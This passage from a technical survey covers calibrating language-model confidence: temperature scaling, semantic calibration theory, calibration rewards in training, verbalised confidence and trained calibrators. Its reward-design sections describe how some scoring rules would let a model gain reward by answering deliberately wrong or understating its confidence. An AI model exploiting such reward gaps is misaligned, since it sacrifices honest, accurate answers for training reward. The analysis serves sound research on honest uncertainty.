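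Staliūnaitė and colleagues themselves use predicted ambiguity to interpret other uncertainty scores. They train one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another to predict errors on unambiguous ones. If a separate predictor gives a question a probability $\hat a$ of being ambiguous, the final error score is

$$\hat c = (1-\hat a)\,E_{\text{unambiguous}} + \hat a\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

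The same high entropy can then count as a warning for an unambiguous question and as mostly harmless for an ambiguous one. These are the PRR values for Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters:

| Questions and score | Ambiguity ignored | True ambiguity labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, six scores combined | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
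| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, six scores combined | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| TriviaQA, repeated prompting | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

Predicted ambiguity usually helped more than the true labels, which is suspicious because the predictor was not very accurate. Its AUROC for this model was 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that the predictions helped more because a probability contains more useful detail than a yes-or-no label. But with repeated prompting on TriviaQA, the predictions nearly tripled the PRR, while the true labels did not help. The predictions therefore probably contain clues about errors that have little to do with ambiguity. The gains with true labels are a better estimate of how much knowing about ambiguity helps. They are at most 0.05 in the table, and at most 0.02 when all six scores are combined.

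All these remedies work with a model that has already been trained. Tomov and colleagues argue for making uncertainty part of the training instead, and cite *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), which trains a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, one after the other. As with the two coins, seeing the first answer doesn't help a model that knows the true distribution. If the first answer changes the model's prediction of the second, the model lacked knowledge. Repeated prompting relies on behavior the model was not trained for, but here training rewards the model for using the first answer exactly as much as it should. However, the method needs training data with two independent answers to the same question, which ordinary text rarely contains.

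## Making confidence match how often the model is right

Most of the scores described so far rank answers, but nobody can tell from a semantic entropy of 0.33 how often such answers are right. Recalibration converts a score into an estimate of that frequency. This is fairly easy for classifiers and regressors as long as new inputs resemble old ones, because developers can correct the number without changing the prediction. For text, developers must first decide which event the number refers to, and the usual correction of adjusting the temperature also changes the answers.

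### Reliability diagrams and their bins

A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by confidence, as the ECE does, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two image classifiers on CIFAR-100. The average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, nearly matched its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.85%. A 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident, with an ECE of 16.53%.

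The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.72 and 62 of them are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.78 and 88 are right. A single bin from 0.7 to 0.8 has an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.75, so the ECE is zero. With bins half as wide, each group has a gap of 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10.

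Narrow bins have the opposite fault. They contain few predictions, so chance can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.8, exactly eight are right only 30% of the time, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.10. The ECE adds up absolute gaps, so these chance gaps do not cancel. Evaluators should therefore report the number of bins (Guo and colleagues used 15) or add measures that don't use bins. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) checks its findings with several versions of the ECE, as well as the log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

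### Correcting a classifier with one number

Guo and colleagues suggest that networks become overconfident because, once they label almost all their training pictures correctly, they can still lower their training loss by raising their confidence in those labels. On CIFAR-100, the later part of training reduced the test error from 29% to 27% but made the predicted probabilities worse, as measured by log loss on the test pictures. Larger networks were also worse calibrated, although Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown a cause.

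Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence with a single number. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls it arguably the most common calibration method. Developers divide all the logits by a temperature, as programs do when they sample text, and choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples held out from training. For logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top probability is 0.87 at a temperature of 1 and 0.67 at a temperature of 2. If only about two thirds of such predictions are right, a temperature of 2 is better.

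Dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order, as does the softmax, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same. However, the way different inputs rank by top probability can change. Logits of (10, 8.5, 0) give a top probability of 0.82 and logits of (10, 7.7, 7.7) give 0.83, but at a temperature of 2 the values are 0.68 and 0.61. The second input's top probability falls further because the higher temperature raises the probabilities of two competing labels. Temperature scaling can therefore change the AUROC a little, while a mapping applied to the top probability could keep the inputs in the same order.

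On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data, reduced it to 2.66%. Matrix scaling, which recombines all the logits with a full table of weights, raised it to 25.49%. Matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters for 100 labels, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out pictures to fit them. Vector scaling, which fits a separate factor for each label, produced nearly the same factor for all of them, which suggests that a single number was enough to describe these networks' miscalibration.

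### Correcting a regressor's intervals

For regressors, calibration applies to predicted quantiles. In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) measure $R(p)$, the share of held-out outcomes that fall below the predicted quantile of level $p$. Calibration requires $R(p) = p$ at every level.

Suppose 110 of 1,000 held-out prices fall below a house-price model's 5% quantile and 110 fall above its 95% quantile. Then $R(0.05)$ is 0.11 and $R(0.95)$ is 0.89, so the model's 90% intervals contain only 78% of the prices. To get a true 90% interval, developers look for the nominal levels at which $R$ equals 0.05 and 0.95. If these are 1% and 99%, the interval for a house with a predicted mean of 300,000 euros and a standard deviation of 20,000 widens from 267,000–333,000 euros to about 253,000–347,000.

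Kuleshov and colleagues recommend estimating $R$ at all levels at once with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. They tested the method on eight small datasets and measured error as the squared gaps between nominal and observed levels. Recalibration reduced this error on all eight datasets for an approximately Bayesian neural network and on six for a Bayesian linear model. On the other two, the linear model's error was already small and rose slightly.

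Prediction intervals should be sharp, meaning as narrow as possible, as well as calibrated. A house-price model that ignores the details of each house and always predicts the spread of prices in the whole country is calibrated, but its intervals are too wide to help a buyer.

### Right on average, wrong for a group

All these corrections make confidence right on average over the held-out data, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a model gives each house a narrow or a wide price interval. If the narrow intervals contain 82% of prices and the wide ones 98%, together they contain 90%, although the width has nothing to do with the house. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case in which such random widths pass the test at every confidence level, not just 90%.

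They propose a stricter test that groups predictions by their standard deviation and compares it with the typical error in each group. Where the predicted $\sigma$ is 20,000 euros, the root mean squared error should also be 20,000. Their correction multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one factor $s$ and leaves the means alone. Minimising the log loss of a bell curve over $n$ held-out cases gives

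$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If errors are typically twice the predicted standard deviation, $s$ is 2. This factor can't correct random interval widths because it multiplies every width by the same amount, but the stricter test would detect them.

A classifier can be calibrated overall but not within particular groups. A diagnosis system that reports 80% confidence might be right for 90% of patients at one hospital and 70% at another. If both hospitals have the same number of patients, 80% is correct on average but wrong at each hospital. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, such as each hospital and each age band, so it doesn't guarantee calibration for groups left off the list.

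Subgroup errors are also hard to measure, because real data contain only one outcome per case. For *ProbabilityBench* (2026), Dai, Tang and colleagues wrote simulations of peer review, credit risk and hidden messages between AI systems, in which they could calculate the exact probability of each outcome. When they estimated multicalibration error from sampled outcomes in the usual way, even the true probabilities had an estimated error above zero in the peer-review and credit simulations. This happened because the measure takes the largest gap over all groups and bins, which picks out chance deviations. An evaluator who finds a gap for one small hospital should first estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce.

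Temperature scaling can also fail when the inputs change. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the later inputs come from the same distribution. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 80% on sharp photographs to 50% on blurred ones, its logits may shrink too little to match, and a temperature fitted on the sharp photographs then leaves it overconfident. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests on damaged photographs, for example, rescaled networks did worse than some other methods.

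### The token, the string or the meaning

A classifier's confidence of 0.8 refers to one label, but a language model's can refer to at least three events. It may be the probability that a particular token comes next, which in a calibrated model matches how often that token follows in real text. It may also be the probability of an exact string, which few users care about, or the probability that the answer has a particular meaning, which a user can compare with how often that meaning is right. For a program that works through many steps, it could also be the probability that the whole run succeeds.

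A model that is calibrated for one kind of event, such as a token being right, may not be calibrated for another, such as the whole answer being right. Suppose all answers are two tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.8. On 80% of the questions both tokens are right, and on the rest both are wrong. Each token's probability matches how often that token is right. But the sequence probability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is lower than the 80% of answers that are right.

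### Why changing the temperature changes the answers

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits by a constant, which changes its confidence in a label such as "cat" but not the label itself. In a language model, the same division changes the distribution from which the model samples each token. The model then writes different texts, so its accuracy can change along with its confidence.

Changing the temperature can also change which text is most probable. In the earlier example of greedy decoding, the best text starting with "B" had a probability of 0.36 and the best text starting with "A" had 0.30. If each first token has only two possible endings, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the "B" text to 0.30 and raises the "A" text to 0.35. This happens because the temperature rescales the probabilities separately at each step, which preserves the order of the tokens at that step but not necessarily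 the order of whole texts.

Changing the temperature can still be useful. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) object that researchers usually sample at a fixed temperature such as 0.5 and check only how well the resulting scores rank answers. They used a loss on individual tokens to fit one temperature to held-out questions with reference answers. They then sampled answers at that temperature, clustered them by meaning and compared the confidence in each cluster with its accuracy.

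Lamb and colleagues tested three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using seven ways of turning clusters into confidence. They report that a fitted temperature improved both calibration and ranking. It also beat methods with many more parameters, including one that predicts a separate temperature for each token. Lamb and colleagues think the flexible methods adapt too closely to filler words, which are frequent but do not affect the meaning. They also recommend answering with the meaning that has the highest confidence, instead of generating a separate greedy answer as earlier studies did, so that the confidence refers to the answer given.

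Developers could follow classifier recalibration more closely by keeping the sampling temperature fixed. They would record the share of samples in the largest cluster of answers that share a meaning, then map that share to accuracy on held-out questions. This would change the reported confidence without changing the answers.

### When base models are calibrated in meaning

Some models may not need this correction. Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration for meanings with a collapsing function, which assigns each possible reply to a question to one of a finite number of classes. As with meaning clusters, the probability of a class is the sum of its texts' probabilities. When the classes are meanings, the largest class probability is the semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches how often the most probable meaning is right. For example, that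 meaning should be right for 70% of the questions with a semantic confidence of 0.7. The definition works for any other way of sorting texts, and a model may be calibrated for one and not for another.

It is surprising that a model trained only to predict the next token should have this property. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the training loss. Suppose that on a group of questions, the semantic confidence $c$ is 0.7 but the accuracy $a$ is only 0.6. An adjusted model could multiply the probability of every text in the top class by $e^\tau$ and rescale so that the total is one again. The average log loss on these questions would change by

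$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log\bigl(1 + c\,(e^{\tau}-1)\bigr) - a\,\tau$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this curve is $c - a$. The curve is convex, so its lowest point is at $\tau = 0$ exactly when confidence equals accuracy. If the model is miscalibrated, adjusting $\tau$ alone can therefore always lower the loss. In the example, a $\tau$ of about −0.44 lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023 per question.

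Nakkiran and colleagues call a model locally loss-optimal if no adjustment of a given kind would lower its loss. They prove that, for any collapsing function, a model is calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for adjustments whose size depends only on its confidence. This holds for any model, regardless of how it was trained.

The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn. A related theorem about neural networks supports this but does not prove it for language models. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it has to lower the right probabilities from the first token on. Nakkiran and colleagues also conjecture that this adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it starts to write, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. They prove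 that a small added circuit could make the adjustment if it had running estimates of the probability that the answer will end in the top class. This means a slightly larger model could represent the adjustment, but it does not show that training would find it.

The theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly. Training on rewards or preferences removes the reason to expect calibration, because this training does not minimise the log loss. Writing out a chain of reasoning can also break calibration, since a model often cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

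The theory also suggests why image classifiers behave differently. Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new text rises. Developers of classifiers care more about the error rate and often keep training after the loss on new images starts to rise, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100.

### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (a set of difficult factual questions) and two collections of maths problems. Each prompt included five example answers and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for the maths problems, a chain of reasoning. They sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and sorted them with text-matching rules or a second language model. They used SmoothECE, which reduces the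 dependence on bins by averaging over neighbouring confidences instead of dividing them at fixed boundaries.

Nearly all base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated, so this kind of calibration does not seem to require much knowledge. A weak model can be well calibrated if its samples are spread over many answers when it is likely to be wrong.

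Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Comparing three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model helps separate the effects of the stages of post-training. The base version and a version trained to imitate good answers were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much worse. This fits the theory, because imitation still minimises the log loss and preference training does not, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

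Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on maths problems. If 30 of 50 samples give the right answer and the other 20 contain various errors, the semantic confidence is 0.6, but over many such problems the most common answer is right close to 100% of the time. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on elementary maths and overconfident on harder problems. A single temperature, or any other correction that always raises or always lowers confidence, could not fix both.

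Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition behind their predictions. They trained small adapters on five sizes of Qwen2.5 to predict the distribution of the model's final answers directly from the question. The original model's calibration error was usually low where the adapter predicted well and high where it predicted badly. Most of the bad cases involved reasoning, but the smallest model had the same problem with one-sentence answers. The test does not require known correct answers, so developers could use it to identify likely poor calibration before anyone has marked the model's output.

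When all of a calibrated model's samples agree, the answer should almost always be right, so the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found should be rare. Post-training may therefore produce some of them, though neither study tests this directly. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect their result to fail on questions unlike the training data as a whole, such as a test made up of popular misconceptions. And taking 50 samples per question requires too much computation for most applications.

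### Training calibration back in

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes one way rewards can damage calibration. Developers often train models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that repeats one wrong answer across samples then gets the same reward as one that gives many different wrong answers, so nothing discourages it from repeating a mistake. The paper's method, CSR, adds a second reward for agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones. Other recent methods, such as *CALIBER* (2026), instead reward the model for stating its confidence accurately.

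For each training question, the model writes eight answers. Let $Q_j$ be 1 if answer $j$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat p_j$ be the share of the other seven answers with the same meaning. The total reward is

$$r_j = Q_j + \lambda\,\bigl[\,Q_j\,\hat p_j + (1-Q_j)(1-\hat p_j)\,\bigr]$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose three of the eight answers say Paris, four say Rome and one says London. With $\lambda = 1$, each correct answer earns 1.29, each "Rome" earns 0.57 and "London" earns 1. The model learns to prefer the right answer, but if it is going to be wrong, it does better not to repeat itself.

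Yu and colleagues trained three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. They tested them on new questions from that set and on three other question sets. Confidence is $e^{-\mathrm{SE}}$, where SE is the semantic entropy of 16 samples. These are the averages over the four sets:

| Model | Training | ECE | AUROC |
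|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | None added | 0.173 | 0.747 |
| | Correctness reward only | 0.186 | 0.767 |
| | CSR | 0.108 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | None added | 0.259 | 0.788 |
| | Correctness reward only | 0.258 | 0.782 |
| | CSR | 0.111 | 0.868 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | None added | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| | Correctness reward only | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| | CSR | 0.130 | 0.805 |

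The improvement was largest on the kind of questions used in training. On HotpotQA, Llama's ECE fell from 0.295 to 0.098, and its AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.913. The smaller gains on the other sets show that the model did more than memorise which HotpotQA questions were hard.

CSR gives somewhat lower accuracy than the correctness reward alone. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 19% to 27% with CSR and to 31% with the correctness reward alone, although the average difference over all four sets was at most two percentage points for each model. The reward formula may explain why. Late in training, when $\lambda$ is 1.2, a single right answer among seven different wrong ones receives a reward of 1, while each wrong answer receives 1.2. The reward therefore favours wrong answers on questions that the model rarely gets right. When Yu and colleagues trained with the calibration reward alone,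 this effect was stronger and accuracy fell to about 3%.

The ECE values in the table also depend on how Yu and colleagues turn entropy into confidence. If 90% of the sampled answers are Paris and 10% are London, their confidence, $e^{-\mathrm{SE}}$, is 0.72, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues' semantic confidence would be 0.9. A model calibrated by one definition can look miscalibrated by the other, so Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other ways of computing confidence from the same samples. CSR did better than both alternatives in 23 of 24 comparisons.

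The exception among the four methods was a classifier fitted to labelled examples, which predicts from the similarities among the samples whether the answer is right. With this classifier, the unmodified Llama model had an average ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.031 after CSR and far below the 0.108 in the table. CSR still raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.792. On Qwen, CSR improved both measures, reducing the ECE from 0.115 to 0.061. Developers who have labelled examples and only want percentages that match how often the model is right may therefore get most of the improvement in calibration without retraining the model, as they would with an ordinary classifier. The stronger reason to retrain is that it makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart, though Yu and colleagues have so far shown this only for short answers to factual questions.

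## Having a model judge its own answers

Predicting whether a free-text answer is right is a two-class problem, even though the answer could have been any string. The input is a question with an answer, and the output is the probability that the answer is right. Paraphrases matter less because nobody has to add up their probabilities. If the right answer is Paris, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are two inputs that should both get a high probability.

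Developers can also train an image classifier to judge its own answers by giving it a separate output that predicts whether the chosen label is wrong. They need pictures that the classifier has not memorised, because a classifier that labels all its training pictures correctly provides no errors to learn from. Similarly, a regressor's variance output estimates how large its error is likely to be.

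For language models, researchers get this probability in several ways:

| Method | Input | Labels | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether an answer is true | Question and proposed answer | None, or a few examples in the prompt | Probability of the token for "true" |
| Predicting whether the model will know the answer | Question only | Share of sampled answers that were right | Probability from an added output |
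| Verbalised confidence | Question and answer | None, unless developers train it | A number or phrase in the reply |
| Probe | The model's hidden state | Answers marked right or wrong | Probability from a small classifier |
| Separate calibrator | Text of the question and answer | Answers marked right or wrong | Probability from a second model |

### The probability that an answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model a question, one of its own sampled answers and two options, (A) for true and (B) for false. The score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as the next token. They tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, maths word problems and programming.

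Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples mainly improved the calibration and changed the ranking less. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. For a question about the third president of the United States, the five might include Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each. These samples give the model some of the information about agreement that semantic entropy uses. Showing them helped less for programs and written-out maths solutions.

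Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of weaker models. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the judging model. One likely reason is that a model already gives a high probability to its own mistakes. This would also explain why P(True) did poorly on the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

Kadavath and colleagues also added an output to a model and trained it to predict, before the model writes anything, whether the model will answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". Log loss is then lowest at a prediction of 20/30, so the added output learns to predict the share of right answers. Its prediction rose when the prompt included a document that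 contained the answer. However, a high share of right answers doesn't always require knowledge. When asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers at random is right about three quarters of the time.

### Confidence as a number or phrase

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write a confidence such as "61%" or "medium" after its answer to an arithmetic question. The confidence it was trained to write was based on its accuracy on that type of question. If it got 32% of one type of subtraction right, every example of that type was labelled 32%. These labels are crude because an easy product such as 10 × 10 gets the same low label as other two-digit multiplications.

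The training set contained about 10,000 additions and subtractions, and the tests used other kinds of questions. Stated confidence was clearly best on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. Its Brier score (where lower is better) was 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the probability of the answer's tokens and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, which was no better than a constant guess (0.153) and worse than the probability of the answer's tokens (0.104).

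Later chat models could state a confidence without special training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) summarises two early findings. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human preferences stated confidences that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidences were too high. Both can be true because preference training can make token probabilities so poorly calibrated that even overconfident statements are better calibrated.

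Stated confidence remains weak in much newer models. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after answering questions from 20 mostly difficult benchmarks. The AUROC was 0.65 for GPT-5-mini, 0.64 for GPT-5.2 and 0.57 for Qwen3.5, and the overall ECE was 0.299. A simple rescaling with labelled answers reduced the ECE to 0.034 but left the overall AUROC at 0.610. Goloburda and colleagues found that stated confidence gets even worse when a question has several right answers.

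### A reward for honest confidence

Under the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence has no effect. Damani and colleagues add a penalty based on the Brier score. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The average reward is then

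$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and reduces the reward otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the model outputs the true probability. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 if the model outputs 0.7, 0.40 if it outputs 1 and 0.45 if it outputs 0.5.

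An honest model earns $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not achieve this, because a model could avoid it completely by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of zero.

Some proper scoring rules fail even when combined with the reward for correctness. If the penalty were the log loss, an honest model would earn $p$ minus the entropy of a $p$ to $1-p$ split. For $p = 0.5$ this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. When $p$ is below about 0.65, the model would earn a higher reward by being deliberately wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that the correctness reward can always outweigh the penalty if the scoring rule is bounded, as the Brier score is.

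The Brier version has a weaker form of the same problem, because it offers little reward for improvement on hard questions. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the average reward by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 under the plain correctness reward.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on the base version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of possible mistakes and a confidence. It trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which come with paragraphs to read. For two thirds of the questions, the researchers removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The new tasks in the table are six other question sets, covering trivia, science, maths and common sense:

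| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model trained to predict errors | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier rewards | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1% with the combined reward and 63.0% with the correctness reward alone. The written analysis improved calibration less than the combined reward did. Removing the analysis raised the ECE of the model trained with the combined reward from 0.03 to 0.09, while asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

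The results were less favourable after training on maths, where the second model ranked answers better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. A short warm-up on written analyses raised the AUROC of the stated confidence to 0.78 as well, but accuracy on other tasks was then 43.8%, compared with 52.5% with the correctness reward alone.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the test on a newer model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, using maths problems for training. On maths, the Brier reward raised the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.76. On new kinds of questions, it reduced the ECE from the original model's 0.34 to 0.22 but raised the AUROC only from 0.65 to 0.66, so there it mostly corrected the scale of the confidence scores.

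Lee and Lee propose that the model should also state a confidence $r$ in its reasoning. With both of their adjustable weights set to 1, their reward is

$$R = z - (q-z)^2 - \begin{cases}(q-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ r^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

On the new questions, their method had an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.69. However, stating the true confidence no longer gives the highest average reward. For an answer with an even chance of being right, the average reward is highest, at 0.20, when $q$ is 0.4 and $r$ is 0.2, while stating the true 0.5 gives at most 0.19. The reward therefore favours understating confidence, which may be part of why it helps on unfamiliar questions, where these models tend to be overconfident.

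### Probes and separate calibrators

Researchers can also train a probe to predict correctness instead of semantic entropy, using answers they have marked right or wrong. Such a probe requires access to the model's internals, and it can be too simple to predict correctness well. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.66 for a full second model that read the question and answer.

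A separate calibrator needs only text, so it also works for commercial models whose probabilities users can't see. Hayes and colleagues released one such calibrator, Pinocchio, in September 2026. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images and trained an adapter on 32,419 marked answers to questions from 20 benchmarks. The answers came from seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Pinocchio takes the question, the answer and the names of the benchmark and the model that wrote the answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is right. A text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters does about as well.

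On 1,953 answers to questions outside the training data, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.863 and an ECE of 0.107. The AUROC was 0.570 for answer length alone and 0.610 for the models' stated confidence. Hayes and colleagues also report an ECE of 0.023, but on an internal validation set.

The AUROC of 0.863 overstates how well Pinocchio separates right from wrong answers to similar questions. The models' accuracy ranged from 17% on one benchmark to 88% on another, so a calibrator can do well in the combined test by giving low scores to answers from hard benchmarks. Within single benchmarks, the AUROC averaged 0.793 and ranged from 0.557 to 0.958. Leaving out the names of the benchmark and the model reduced the combined AUROC to 0.813.

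Hayes and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so that question difficulty could not help tell them apart. On 397 questions where the models disagreed, the AUROC was 0.726. Pinocchio's score therefore depends on the answer itself, but it may not depend on whether the answer fits the question, since the overall AUROC was still 0.805 when the question was left blank. Some of that performance may come from written-out solutions that repeat the problem, and some from the tone or format of the answer.

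On 700 difficult questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.476 for semantic entropy with ten samples. The same semantic entropy program reached 0.740 on TriviaQA. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference partly to wrong solutions that the model repeats in every sample and partly to an entailment model that cannot compare answers several paragraphs long.

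### The cost of labels

Supervised methods can learn to detect errors that a model makes every time, which methods based on agreement miss. But they need thousands of marked answers, and marking costs little only where a program can do it. When another language model marks the answers, as GPT-5-mini did for five of Pinocchio's benchmarks, the calibrator learns to predict that model's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

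A trained calibrator may also depend on the tasks it has seen. The table combines results from Kadavath, Damani, Lee and Hayes and their colleagues:

| Predictor | Training tasks | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added output, 52-billion-parameter model | Trivia | 0.86 | 0.61 to 0.93 |
| Second model, Qwen2.5 | HotpotQA | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Second model, Qwen2.5 | Maths | 0.78 | 0.55 |
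| External estimator, Qwen3 | Maths | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Pinocchio | 15 of 20 benchmarks | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the first row, 0.93 is for arithmetic and 0.61 for story completion. The large drops in the other rows all follow training on a single kind of task, which suggests that the variety of training tasks matters. When Kadavath and colleagues trained on four tasks instead of only trivia, the AUROC on maths word problems rose from 0.62 to 0.75, although neither training set included such problems.

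Pinocchio's result comes from four runs, each leaving out five benchmarks. The test was fairly easy because some of the remaining benchmarks were closely related to those left out. For instance, the run that excluded the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam kept the questions with images. When Hayes and colleagues left out whole subject areas, the ECE was 0.271. Rescaling with about 100 labelled answers from the new area reduced it to 0.050 but could not fix the ranking, which had also got worse.

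Pinocchio generalizes better to new models than to new subjects. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 on thirteen models that were not in the training data, including GPT-6 Astra. This depended on including weaker models' answers in the training data. When it was trained on answers from only the four strongest models, its AUROC averaged 0.649 on eleven new models.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) try to avoid labels altogether. They collect words that express doubt or certainty and calculate which changes in the hidden state would make the model more likely to write them. The difference between the changes for the two groups of words gives a direction for doubt. To compute their score, they measure how far the hidden state points in such directions when the model finishes reasoning, then multiply this by the average token entropy. They report that, in tests with three reasoning models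 and four benchmarks, the score worked more reliably on new tasks than supervised methods did.

### Does stated confidence only imitate people?

Language models learn from text in which people write "I'm 90% sure". A stated 90% might therefore only imitate what people tend to write after such an answer, and be unrelated to anything in the model that tracks errors. A user could still rely on imitated confidence if it were calibrated, but the calibration would probably fail wherever the model's abilities differ from people's.

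Lin and colleagues chose arithmetic because copying human confidence would have given the wrong numbers. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on problems such as 2 × 3 × 7. Its training labels did show which types of problem it got wrong, and it could have learned these from the questions alone. However, they found that simple clues, such as the size of the numbers, could not explain the results. Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as training on 10,000, which suggests that the model already had much of the information.

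Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. If the added output only predicted how hard a question is in general, it would predict both models' success equally well. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, but the effect was small, so the output probably reflects mostly general difficulty.

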